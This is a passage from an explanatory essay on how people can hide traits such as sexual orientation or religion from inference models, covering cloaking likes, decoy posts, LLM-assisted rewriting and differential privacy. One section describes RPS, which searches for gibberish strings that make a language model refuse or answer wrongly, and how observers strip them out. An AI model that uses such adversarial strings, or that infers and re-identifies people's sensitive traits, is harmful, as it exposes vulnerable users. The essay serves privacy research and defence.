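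These experiments are encouraging for a company that wants to publish a data set, but less so for a single user. A user can't see which details go with which politics across the whole network, or remove a detail from everybody at once, as the researchers could. Lindamood and colleagues also doubted that a social network would remain useful if its members hid both kinds of information.

Users can't fully hide their links through their own settings. According to the same survey, Dey and colleagues (2012) estimated the ages of more than a million Facebook users in New York City from their friends' ages and the links between friends of friends. The estimates were within a few years for most users, including people who had hidden their friend lists. Age is probably unusually easy to infer from friends, because so many people befriend their classmates.

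### How cloaking picks the likes to hide

Users could hide a trait more easily if the model's owner revealed which likes mattered. Cloaking uses this information to hide chosen items from the model so that it no longer assigns the trait. Chen and colleagues proposed that a platform could offer cloaking as a tool. The user's friends would still see a cloaked like, but the platform's model would treat the user as if they had never clicked it.

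The tool looks for what the researchers call the evidence counterfactual, the smallest set of likes without which the model would not have made its prediction. Their version of the 2013 model adds up the weights of a user's likes and flags the tenth of users with the highest scores, much as an advertiser might. To cloak a flagged user, the tool hides the like with the largest weight, then the next largest, until the score falls below the cutoff. Because the score is a sum of the weights, this order hides as few likes as possible.

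Suppose a man has a score of 2.1, the cutoff is 1.0, and his three heaviest likes have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 (the numbers are invented). Hiding them one by one lowers his score to 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, so he has to hide all three to fall below the cutoff. Chen and colleagues counted the likes this way for every flagged user and averaged the counts for each of 23 traits.

| Trait | All flagged users | Flagged users who have the trait | Flagged users who do not |
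|---|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| Lesbian (women) | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 |

Men who stated their orientation had nearly 200 likes on average, so hiding six sounds easy. Across all the traits, users had to hide only about 2% to 3% of their likes.

But the average of 5.7 is misleading, because most of the men it covers were straight. The three figures for gay men in the table are consistent only if about a third of the men flagged as gay were gay. The rest were straight men flagged by mistake, who needed to hide only about three likes each, while gay men had to hide about eleven. The gap was even wider for religion. Muslim users had to hide about 28 likes, compared with three for users wrongly flagged as Muslim.

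Cloaking is therefore better at correcting a false prediction than at concealing a trait that the model has predicted correctly. It is some help to a straight man who is wrongly predicted to be gay in a country where that accusation is dangerous. People who do have the sensitive trait have the most reason to hide it, but they have to hide more of their data to do so.

In a longer working paper from 2015, Chen and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. People who really have a trait tend to show it in many of their likes, whereas someone flagged by mistake may have only a few misleading ones. People who have the trait may also rank near the top of the flagged group, further above the cutoff. The researchers did not determine why the difference was so large for Muslims.

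They also measured how much the connections between likes matter. They gave each user the same number of likes but drew them at random, with popular pages more likely to come up, and repeated this 1,000 times. With these random likes, flagged users needed to hide fewer than two on average for all but three of the traits, and fewer than four for those three. With their real likes, they needed to hide more for every trait, usually several times more. A person's interests are related, so a user who hides one revealing like often has others that reveal the same trait.

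Averages also conceal large differences between users. The paper plots results for two men whom the model rated as likely to be gay. Hiding fewer than ten likes sharply reduced that probability for one and hardly changed it for the other.

### Just below the cutoff

The tool stops as soon as a user drops out of the top tenth. With the bell curves used earlier and an AUC of 0.88, a man just below that cutoff would still have about a 12% probability of being gay, compared with a base rate of 4.6% in this sample. An observer who flagged the top fifth of users instead of the top tenth would still include him.

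The owner of the model can also make cloaking much harder by changing the algorithm. When Chen and colleagues replaced logistic regression with naive Bayes, the average number of likes users had to hide across the 23 traits rose from about 7 to 51. It rose from 5.7 to 17.8 for gay men, from 11.7 to 31.1 for Muslims, and from 10 to 321 for women trying to hide their gender.

Because of the double counting described earlier, a man who likes five musicals scores far above the cutoff, and he has to hide most of those likes to get below it.

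The working paper reports that this change reduced AUC by only about 5% on average, excluding gender prediction. A company could therefore give its users a cloaking button and still choose a model that makes the button tedious to use. This could happen unintentionally, since naive Bayes is a common, simple method that a company might choose for other reasons.

### What happens as new likes arrive

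Chen and colleagues looked at a single moment, but people keep liking things. Goethals and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts, using the models described earlier and flagging roughly the top 5% of users instead of the top 10%.

They illustrate the problem with a user they call John, whom the model flagged as a Republican based on 88 likes. To avoid the label, he had to hide just two of them, "Conservative" and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. Later, when he had 175 likes, the model flagged him again even though those two were still hidden. His new likes included Sarah Palin and Tea Party Patriots.

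The researchers therefore tried hiding whole groups of related likes, using the 50 groups described earlier. "Conservative" belonged to the group about right-wing politics and Chick-fil-A to the one about Christianity, so they hid all of John's likes in both groups. The tool also automatically hid any new like that fell into either group.

| John's profile | Likes left visible | Score | Cutoff | Flagged as Republican? |
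|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first, nothing hidden | 88 | 0.161 | 0.148 | Yes |
| At first, two likes hidden | 86 | 0.140 | 0.148 | No |
| At first, two groups hidden | 72 | 0.120 | 0.148 | No |
| Later, two likes hidden | 173 | 0.225 | 0.194 | Yes |
| Later, two groups hidden | 149 | 0.126 | 0.194 | No |

The cutoff rose because other users had gained likes too, which raised the scores of the top 5%.

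John's case was typical. Among users who hid individual likes to avoid being flagged as male, 57.6% were still protected after adding 10% new likes, but only 21.5% were after doubling their likes. When they hid whole groups of likes instead, 86.6% were still protected after doubling. The pattern was the same for women, Democrats and Republicans, and more than 80% of the people who had hidden likes to avoid being flagged as Republican were eventually flagged again.

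Goethals and colleagues did not follow these users over time. The data had no dates, so they simulated the passage of time by removing a random half of each person's likes, cloaking the rest, and gradually putting the removed half back. The "new" likes therefore came from the same mixture as the old ones. Real people's interests change, which might make protection last longer. Protection might end sooner for a man who becomes more open with his friends over the years.

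The percentages also cover only users whom the model would have flagged at both the start and the end if they had hidden nothing. Excluding people whom it would have stopped flagging anyway is a sensible way to test cloaking, but the 21.5% figure therefore describes users with persistent evidence of the trait, not everyone who might use the tool.

### Why protection lasted longer for sexual orientation

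Cloaking individual likes held up better for sexual orientation than for gender or politics, especially for women flagged as lesbian. Goethals and colleagues suggest that the result for these women arose because few of them were actually lesbian, which makes it less reassuring for people hiding their orientation.

The bell-curve calculation supports them. Given the AUCs and shares of flagged users in their study, about one in eight women flagged as lesbian would be lesbian, and about two in five men flagged as gay would be gay. Nearly everyone flagged as male would be a man. A straight woman flagged because of a few coincidental likes has no particular reason to keep adding similar ones, so the protection she gets from hiding them lasts.

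In the study, when users hid individual likes, those who had the trait lost their protection more often than those flagged by mistake. Hiding whole groups of likes almost eliminated this difference, which makes it the more useful method for the people who need cloaking most.

For a very small number of women flagged as lesbian, hiding whole groups of likes gave less protection than hiding individual likes, even before any new likes were added. This is probably because a group can contain likes that lower the score as well as likes that raise it.

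The researchers also tried hiding enough individual likes to take a user out of the top 10%, rather than just the top 5%. This gave extra protection at first, but it wore off quickly because new likes could still raise the score. In another variation, they replaced the original 50 groups with Facebook's own page categories, such as "Public Figure". This hid more pages but protected people less well, presumably because "Public Figure" puts Sarah Palin in the same group as every other famous person.

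### What the user gives up

Hiding groups also removes information the user might want the platform to have. Of John's 175 likes, 173 stayed visible to the model when he hid two individual pages, but only 149 when he hid two groups. The platform might then recommend less Christian music to him, even though he only wanted to stop receiving political ads.

To estimate how much hiding likes weakens other predictions, Goethals and colleagues tested how well the remaining likes predicted five personality traits, such as Openness and Extraversion. Hiding groups of likes reduced accuracy more than hiding individual likes, and the loss was greatest for users hiding their gender, followed by those hiding their politics. The loss was fairly small in most cases, but the researchers note that they could not tell how much even a small loss would matter to a user or a company.

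Someone in serious danger could cloak everything. The model would then predict from its starting value alone, but the person would also lose recommendations based on likes. That may be a reasonable trade for a closeted man in Senegal, if he trusts the company to ignore the data it still holds.

### Hiding from a model you cannot see

Cloaking depends on the platform, which has to show users which likes matter, leave those likes out of its predictions, and keep using a model for which the advice is still correct. Chen and colleagues assumed in their working paper that the model stayed fixed while people hid their likes. A user who fears a data broker, a police force or a stranger with a copy of their public profile gets no such help, and has to guess which model the observer uses and what it has learned.

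Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022), in *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, tested this harder situation on Twitter, using people who had tweeted for or against atheism, abortion, feminism, climate change or Hillary Clinton. The profile items to be changed were accounts the person followed, or accounts and websites mentioned in their tweets. The researchers used one classifier to choose which items to change, then checked whether four classifiers, including that one, could still predict which side the person was on.

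Removing the most revealing items barely affected three of the four classifiers. The likely reason, according to Waniek and colleagues, is that the rest of the profile still indicated the person's real opinion.

Adding misleading items, called obfuscation, worked much better. When people appeared to follow or mention accounts typical of the other side, three of the four classifiers did worse than random guessing. The fourth, a neural network, was the least accurate before obfuscation but the hardest to mislead.

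Obfuscation can make a person appear to hold the opposite view. These classifiers had only two possible outputs, so a person who hid their support for atheism began to look like an opponent of it rather than neutral. The researchers also trained all four classifiers before changing any profiles. An observer who knew that people were adding decoys could train a new classifier on altered profiles, and the study does not show how well the decoys would work against it. It also did not test whether the decoys would fool human readers.

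Without software, people are poor at choosing what to change. Waniek and colleagues showed 1,143 American Twitter users 54 of the clues their classifier relied on most, such as following a particular account or using a particular word, and asked what opinion each one suggested. More than half the participants got the answer right for only 20 of the 54. On average, they recognised 50% of the clues about atheism and 33% of those about feminism. Most participants had no special knowledge of the accounts involved, so people who follow those accounts might do better.

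A later experiment, reported in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (Waniek, Suri and colleagues, 2023), tested how well people choose what to hide or change. Each of the 1,168 participants had a task, such as concealing which country a set of 16 photographs came from. They could remove three photographs from a list of eight, of which four would make a large difference to the algorithm's prediction and four would make very little. Another task was to conceal a friendship by adding or removing other links in a small artificial network. In both tasks, people did about as well as random choice, and an algorithm that chose what to change did far better.

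The participants had no training and were not protecting secrets of their own. A gay man who has spent years hiding his sexuality may know better than they did what leads other people to guess it. But he would not necessarily know that a model was using his taste for *Desperate Housewives* as evidence.

Waniek and colleagues therefore proposed an automated assistant that would warn users about revealing activity and suggest changes. Like antivirus software, it would need continual updates, because the classifiers would keep changing. Other researchers have worked on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that automatically alters the record of a user's preferences to make traits such as gender harder to infer while keeping the recommendations useful. *RAID* (2025) builds a defence into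 the recommender's training, which only the company that trains it can do.

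## Does deleting or rewriting posts work better?

Users can only show or hide a like, but they can reword a post. A man who has written "my husband" could delete the post or change the phrase to "my partner". So far, rewriting with a language model's help has blocked a larger share of inferences than deletion has. But no study has compared the two on the same people, and the tests covered traits such as age, sex and location, not religion or sexuality.

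### Removing names and other identifiers

The simplest defence is software that finds and blanks out names, places, dates and similar details. It leaves indirect clues in place, such as the hook turn that pointed to Melbourne.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, ran a commercial masking tool from Microsoft on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their 2023 test, then asked GPT-4 to infer the same eight attributes. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 66.3%. The tool also made the comments hard to read by replacing each detail with asterisks.

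Masking does not reliably conceal who wrote a text either. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, at least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of cases. The study tested identification rather than trait inference, but an observer who knows a writer's name can look up their friends and other accounts.

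### Deleting the posts behind an inference

Deletion would be easier if users knew which posts revealed sensitive traits. *GraphProfiler* was designed to identify those posts. It turns a user's posts into a network of people, places, habits and events (not a friendship graph) and links each item to the post it came from. When the program predicts a trait, it cites the items it relied on and, through them, the original posts.

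The main test used 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users. The researchers had removed comments that stated a user's age or sex outright, so only indirect clues remained. The median share of a user's comments cited in a prediction was 2.6% for age and 3.1% for sex. For a user with the average of about 450 comments, that is about 12 comments for age and 14 for sex.

They then tested the cited posts in two ways. In one test, they gave a model only those posts to see whether the posts were enough to infer the trait. In the other, they deleted the posts, rebuilt the network from what was left and tried to infer the trait again. This second test covered 30 users in each data set and only traits that the program had already inferred correctly, so the program's success rate started at 100%.

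| What the model had to work with | Real Reddit histories | Synthetic histories |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cited posts | 51.9% | 58.2% |
| Only the same number of random posts | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Everything except the cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| Everything except the same number of random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |

About a dozen posts often revealed a trait on their own, but deleting them usually didn't hide it. Almost three-quarters of the correct inferences about real users were still correct after the deletions.

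Even the drop from 100% to 73.3% overstates the effect. Deleting 3% of someone's comments at random should remove very little evidence, yet about 12% of the predictions failed afterwards. Some were probably borderline and would have changed on any second run. The 15-percentage-point difference between deleting the cited posts and deleting random ones is a fairer estimate of what the cited posts contributed. The estimate is still rough, since the percentages match 44 and 53 correct answers out of 60, a difference of perhaps only nine predictions.

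Some of the surviving predictions may have been correct by chance, however, since a random guess about someone's sex is right about half the time.

*GraphProfiler* attributes the surviving inferences to other posts that contain similar clues. It suggests deleting or rewriting the cited posts, running the program again, and doing the same with any posts it cites next. The researchers did not test how many rounds this would take. In the synthetic histories, deletion hid location, place of birth, income and sex more effectively than it hid education or relationship status. Religion could be easy to hide for someone who mentions a mosque once a year but very hard for someone whose weekly routine centers on one.

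### Rewriting until the model cannot tell

Staab and colleagues use one language model to infer whatever attributes it can from a text and explain its reasoning. A second model uses that explanation to remove the clues or make them vaguer. The two steps repeat on the edited text until the first model can infer nothing more or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

Several rounds of editing may be necessary because a person can reveal the same thing twice. Someone might write that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are 25 now. Removing only one of these statements would not hide their age.

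With GPT-4 both guessing and editing, accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five, a much larger reduction than masking achieved. The guesses seem to be essential, because five rounds of editing by GPT-4 without seeing them protected people less than two rounds with them. Paraphrasing software hardly helped.

Rewriting posts removed precise details much better than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of the cities in the test, but 46.1% of the countries. Inferring someone's city often depends on one landmark or street, whereas their country also shows in spelling, prices, sport and the time of day they post. Religion and sexuality are probably more like countries, since many small things can point to them.

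The subject of a post can also reveal a trait after every direct statement of it is gone. In one case, the editing model removed every other sign that a writer was female, but the post was still about which shade of lipstick to wear, and the first model correctly inferred her gender. Hiding it would have meant changing the subject. Staab and colleagues weren't sure whether to count such a text as anonymised, since the inference rested on a stereotype and would be wrong about some writers.

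They named sexual preferences as a topic for future research. A test of that trait would need to report precision and recall as well as accuracy, because the trait is rare.

Fifty people rated rewritten versions of synthetic comments instead of the Reddit ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten versions 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Microsoft's masking. But further rounds of rewriting, which increased protection, lowered the meaning score from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

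People who rewrite without this kind of help do much worse. Wang and Feamster told survey participants which attribute a model could infer from a short text and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent this. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts after one simple request. Even among the texts in which it found something to change, a tool for removing identifiers succeeded with 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words.

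Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. In one text, for example, the phrase "driving them around" implied that its author was a taxi driver, and a participant changed it to giving people rides. Leaving details out, using more general terms and being deliberately vague all worked better. Participants sometimes did better than ChatGPT. When ChatGPT rewrote a ghost story about the Munich Residenz, it changed the location to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the city was still recognisable. A participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, which hid the city.

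### Making the model refuse

Yan and colleagues' system, TRACE-RPS, combines rewriting with a different kind of defence. The rewriting half, TRACE, follows the same cycle of guessing and editing but also gives the editing model a list of the words that most influence a language model just before it guesses. The editing model also receives a step-by-step account of how the guess follows from the text, with the revealing phrases quoted at each step.

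On real Reddit comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.6% to 30.0%, while Staab and colleagues' method reduced it to 41.4%. The test apparently covered only about 70 labels, since all the percentages are multiples of one-seventieth.

The other half, RPS, adds a short string of text to the otherwise unchanged post. A program finds the string by trial and error, making random changes and keeping those that make a particular model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or an apology. The model then refuses to answer when asked about the author's age or income. This reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 57.1% to zero on one set of synthetic comments. A model from Alibaba tended to answer anyway, so the researchers searched instead for strings that produced a wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%.

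An observer can get around this fairly easily. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o remove odd-looking text before Llama 3.1 read the comments, accuracy rose from zero back to 33.9%. An observer can also guess whenever the model refuses to answer. If refusals are counted as random guesses, the success rate under RPS was 13% to 18% on that data set. The strings would not stop a human reader either, and friends might well ask about the gibberish at the end of someone's posts.

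The scores for preserving meaning should also be read with caution. When GPT-4o did the editing, a language model gave TRACE about 87 out of 100 for preserving meaning, staying readable and not making things up. But in the paper's example, a man in Montreal recalls his teenage obsession with James Bond and Sean Connery, and the rewritten version is about "famous movies" and "a person in a city", which would leave the film fans he was writing for with little to reply to.

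### Adding misleading posts

A user can also add posts that suggest different traits, rather than changing existing ones. *Multifaceted Privacy* (Zakhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes Aegis, a tool that suggests topics for these posts. Aegis assumes an observer who looks up what sort of people write about each topic and averages the results over all of a user's posts.

In one example, a white man in California wants to hide his gender but not his ethnicity or location. After he tweets in support of a local basketball team, a topic far more popular with men, an observer's estimate that he is male is 43 percentage points higher than the estimate that he is female. Aegis suggests topics that are popular with white women in California. A post about women in technology reduces the gap to 19 points, one about organic food to 11, and one about bodybuilding to 7. Aegis then treats his gender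 as hidden because the gap is below its 10-point limit.

Users needed between zero and four extra posts for each original post, depending on how revealing it was. Hiding which state they lived in took an average of one extra post for a weakly revealing topic and four for a strongly revealing one. Someone who often wrote about strongly revealing topics could therefore end up writing several decoys for every post they wanted to publish. Aegis suggests only the topics, and users have to write the decoys themselves so that the style matches.

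The suggestions also have to fit what the user's followers expect. Zakhary and colleagues point out that an activist who opposes a border wall would damage her reputation if she posted in favour of it just to hide where she lives.

Aegis was tested only on simulated new accounts, against an observer who used the same topic statistics as the tool. A language model can use specific clues as well as typical topics. If the man in California mentions his prostate exam once, posts about organic food will not cancel out that clue.

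A decoy for a language model would have to contain false details. *IncogniText*, a method described in *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), rewrites text to include false attributes instead of only removing true ones. In the test by Wen and Li, false details halved the models' average identification accuracy, but several models flagged the contradictions and classed them as errors in the transcript. A gay man using false details might invent a girlfriend, and he would have to keep the story consistent for years, including with people who know him.

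### A stronger model, an older copy and a list of friends

The tests above mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. Some of the results show how protection changes with the observer's model. GPT-4o did all the rewriting for the table, and the figures are how often each observer correctly inferred an attribute of the fictional people in SynthPAI.

| Observer's model | Original text | Rewritten by the method of Staab and colleagues | Rewritten by TRACE | Original text plus RPS string |
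|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% | not tested |

The stronger models inferred more from the same rewritten text, but rewriting still removed about half of their correct answers. There is no similar evidence that the RPS strings work against stronger models. The program that finds the strings needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which GPT-4o and Gemini do not provide in the form it requires.

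An observer whose model can search the web is stronger still. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested anonymization methods on 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had identified. After a standard tool removed the identifiers, three models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the people. Rewriting the interviews with Staab and colleagues' method reduced this to between 10 and 12. The team's own method, AURA, first uses web search to find which details could lead to the person. It reduced the number to between zero and seven, while keeping 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want. Again, these results concern identity, so they don't show whether the rewritten interviews still revealed anyone's religion.

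Staab and colleagues found that larger models were better both at inferring personal traits from posts and at rewriting posts to hide them. But a user rewrites a post once, with the model available that day, while an observer can save the rewritten post and try again with every new model.

Deleting or rewriting a post does not hide the original from someone who already has a copy. The Reddit comments in these tests were already in several large public collections, from which users could not delete them. An observer who compared an old copy with the current page could also see exactly what the user had removed, and might find the removal more suspicious than the original post. Aegis works only for new accounts, since an observer could tell older posts from those that came with decoys. Rewriting posts before publishing them avoids the problem, but does not help with posts already published.

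Editing a user's posts does not remove the evidence from their friends. In the invented example from earlier, three openly gay friends out of 50 gave a man a 45% probability of being gay. If his posts multiply the odds by four, the probability rises to 77%. Rewriting those posts so that they gave no evidence either way would only bring it back down to 45%. Zakhary and colleagues left this problem for later work. They suggested that Aegis might recommend accounts to follow as well as topics, so that a user's connections would also be consistent with several values of the sensitive trait.

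Comments from other people can also reveal a user's traits. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) accurately inferred users' gender, age, religion and diet using only the public comments directed at them. These comments were more revealing than the users' own language. For example, a Muslim woman who never mentions her faith can still receive Eid greetings. *Recipient Profiling* (2024) later found that three language models could predict the gender of a message's recipient better than chance.

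### Is it worth the trouble?

On a hopeful reading of the *GraphProfiler* results, a few posts carry much of the evidence, so a user might need to review a dozen comments instead of several hundred, and could reword them instead of deleting them. Staab and colleagues estimated that a round of rewriting with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, and that five rounds with a small Llama model cost about a fifth of a cent. A small model can also run on the user's own device, so no company has to see the original text. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model to rewrite text, infer attributes from the result and judge how much meaning is left.

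But a single program using GPT-4o picked out those dozen comments, and another model might rely on different ones. In the same study, a simpler profiler that read each user's whole history at once was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for *GraphProfiler*, among users for whom every method gave an answer. The researchers did not check whether deleting the cited comments would have stopped the simpler profiler. As with likes, the user has to guess which model the observer uses, so success against one program is only limited evidence of safety.

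The posts that reveal most about someone may also be the ones they care about most. Deleting the cited comments changed the real Reddit histories by only 2.8 points on a rough automated measure of meaning, but a post in which a woman mourns her wife would also be only a small part of a long history by that measure. If she deletes it, she also loses the replies from people who knew the couple, and if she had never posted it, nobody would have written those replies.

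## Could any rule for hiding data guarantee secrecy?

The defences described so far made particular programs less accurate, and a better program might undo them. A guarantee would have to hold against any observer, whatever software they use. For that, everything visible about a person must be statistically independent of the trait, which means that seeing it leaves the probability of the trait unchanged:

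P(trait | everything visible) = P(trait)

To guarantee secrecy for the men in the 2013 study, a rule would have to keep the probability that a man was gay at 4.3%, whatever he or his friends showed. Every possible profile would have to be equally common among gay and straight men, so that seeing it left the odds unchanged.

The condition applies to the whole record, so checking one item at a time isn't enough. Suppose that half of gay men and half of straight men like page A, and the same is true of page B. Neither like on its own is evidence of a man's orientation. But if every gay man likes both pages or neither, and every straight man likes exactly one, the two pages together reveal each man's orientation.

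Very little of what people share on a social network would meet this condition. A birthday could probably stay, but to hide religion, a platform would have to remove first names, home towns, friend lists and most holiday photographs, or replace them with random ones. Hiding sexual orientation as well would rule out more, because a gay man who wants to meet other gay men through the site needs his profile to give some sign of his orientation, at least to them.

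Even then, the guarantee would cover only what the profile adds to what a stranger could guess from the base rate.

### When saying nothing is a clue

A blank field is also visible information. Suppose a population of 1,000 people is 90% Christian and 10% Muslim, and 60% of the Christians and 20% of the Muslims state their religion.

| Group | State their religion | Say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
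| Christians | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Muslims | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 440 people who say nothing, 80 are Muslim, so a silent user has about an 18% chance of being Muslim, rather than 10%. Silence is twice as common among Muslims as among other users, so it doubles the odds that a user is Muslim, just as a like with the same ratio would.

If 90% of the Christians stated their religion, only 90 of them would be silent, and the probability that a silent user is Muslim would rise to 47%, even though the Muslims had done nothing differently.

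The platform could bring the figure back to 10% by hiding two-thirds of the Christians' statements at random, so that 80% of each group appeared silent. Or it could remove the field for everyone. Either rule works because it makes silence equally common in both groups, but users' likes and friends would still be evidence of their religion.

Optional privacy settings can create the same problem. If gay men hide their friend lists twice as often as straight men do, a hidden list raises the probability that a man is gay from 4.3% to about 8%.

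### Dalenius's aim and Dwork's proof

Statisticians who publish census and survey results have long faced a similar problem. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), he counted it as disclosure even if the data only made a guess about someone more accurate.

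The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this aim. In *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006), she illustrates the proof with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is secret, and an observer knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer can work out her height from a database that gives women's average heights by nationality, even if Gross isn't in it.

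The proof turns this into a general method. Suppose a platform is about to publish the number of Muslims in a town, and outsiders think it equally likely to be odd or even. Someone who has seen the data knows this number and whether a particular woman is Muslim. They write a note saying either "she is Muslim if the number is odd" or "she is Muslim if the number is even". If she is Muslim, they choose the version that matches the true number, and if she isn't, they choose the other. The note is useless by itself, but together with the published number it reveals her religion.

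Dwork's proof works for secrets of any length, using the database's answers as a key to scramble the secret. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because an observer can recover the same key from slightly different answers. The proof requires only that people can't fully predict the answers in advance, which is true of any useful database. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but an intended reader of a published database can also be the eavesdropper.

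Ordinary knowledge can play the same part as the note, so the problem doesn't depend on someone who already knew the secret. Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, give the example of a study linking smoking to lung cancer. Anyone who knows that Bob smokes learns from the study that he is at higher risk. Dalenius's rule would therefore forbid publishing it, though the rule would allow a program that ignores its data and always prints "0".

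A weaker rule would let beliefs change a little. In one version that Cohen and colleagues discuss, a data release may not change a probability by more than a tenth of its original value, so a 10% chance that someone is Muslim would have to stay between 9% and 11%. The silence in the invented population would break that rule. Cohen and colleagues object that a study could report only what people more or less believed already under it.

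### What differential privacy promises

Since no rule could protect people from facts about the population, Dwork proposed protecting them from the effects of taking part. A program is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by no more than a set factor:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, since the factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

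*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains the scale of ε with a test of whether a database includes someone. If the test wrongly flags 5% of people who are not in the database, it can correctly flag at most about 8% of those who are when ε is 0.5. When ε is 3, that limit rises to 100%, which means no protection against this test.

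The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose 90,000 Christians and 10,000 Muslims have stated their religion, and 9,000 of the Christians and 2,000 of the Muslims like a certain page. One person can change these counts by at most 1, so adding noise with a typical size of about 10 gives an ε of 0.1 (treating the group sizes as public). The published counts might be 8,988 and 2,007. Liking the page still almost exactly doubles the odds that someone is Muslim, so the estimated chance that a newcomer who likes it is Muslim rises from 10% to 18%, as it would without the noise.

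Noise of this size would swamp a page with three likes, but rare pages seem to add little to such predictions anyway.

Kifer and colleagues make the same point about the 2013 study. Someone could use a differentially private program to find how likes correlate with sexual orientation and religion, and anyone could then apply the pattern to a user whose likes are public. They attribute the loss of privacy to the public likes rather than to the program, though they accept that the inference might feel like a privacy harm to a user who did not know about the correlation. Facebook paid for their paper and retained four of the five authors as advisers, who kept editorial control. The fifth worked for the company during the early drafting.

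Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) report in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the predictions appeared to be as accurate with differentially private census data as with the earlier 2010 data.

The protection also weakens when the same secret appears in many people's data. If ε is 0.1 for one person, it is 5 for a group of 50 friends, and the factor rises to about 148.

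Some systems protect each single action rather than a person's full record. This weaker protection lets a user deny having liked a particular page, but may not hide the overall pattern of their likes. Facebook used it when releasing data about shared web links to researchers, but added enough noise to protect the full records of most users fairly well.

Differential privacy is still useful because it makes it hard to tell from a published model whether a volunteer took part in a study or what that volunteer liked. But it does not directly limit how accurately someone can predict a sensitive attribute, so *RAPID* (2026) recommends measuring that risk separately.

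### Is the prediction a breach of privacy?

Bun and colleagues, who include Dwork, say that inferring something about a person from a pattern in the population does not violate that person's privacy. In their example, which also involves smoking, researchers linked smoking to cancer before a smoker, Mr S, was born. The discovery can't have violated his privacy, even though others can infer from it that his risk is raised. Calling this a violation, they argue, would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that a prediction based on name and address would change if the person moved, so it describes a relationship in the population and not the individual.

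*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) counts an unwanted inference as a breach only if including the person's own data caused it. By that test, Gaydar's model did not breach the privacy of the 947 MIT men who stated no orientation, because none of them was among its training examples.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022), the philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. His example is a man who proudly tells his neighbour about his pickup truck. The neighbour has trained a model on public data and uses it to infer that the man probably votes Republican, which the man wanted to keep private. Mainz sees no violation at any point because each step was legitimate.

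Rumbold and Wilson disagree in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to support medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to hide. A researcher discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers. In their view, she gave up her privacy over the DNA but not over the disorder, because nobody can waive a right without meaning to. Mainz replies that people sometimes do consent by accident. He also thinks their view is too demanding, since the neighbour might have to cover his ears whenever the man mentioned his truck.

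In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that the retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy from the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose information expose others who never agreed to it. The more representative those few are, the less other people can protect themselves by refusing to disclose.

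Loi and Christen (2019) take a position in between. They accept that people have an interest in what others can infer about them, but doubt that a right should protect that interest.

### Applying the arguments to sexuality

The smoking comparison is convincing for the general finding. When Kosinski and colleagues reported that liking *Desperate Housewives* was moderately indicative of being gay, they did not reveal any particular man's orientation. The comparison is less convincing when someone applies the model to a named man. Mr S may benefit from learning his risk, but a closeted man already knows his orientation, and the prediction can only help other people find out. He also can't change his friends and tastes as easily as he can change his address.

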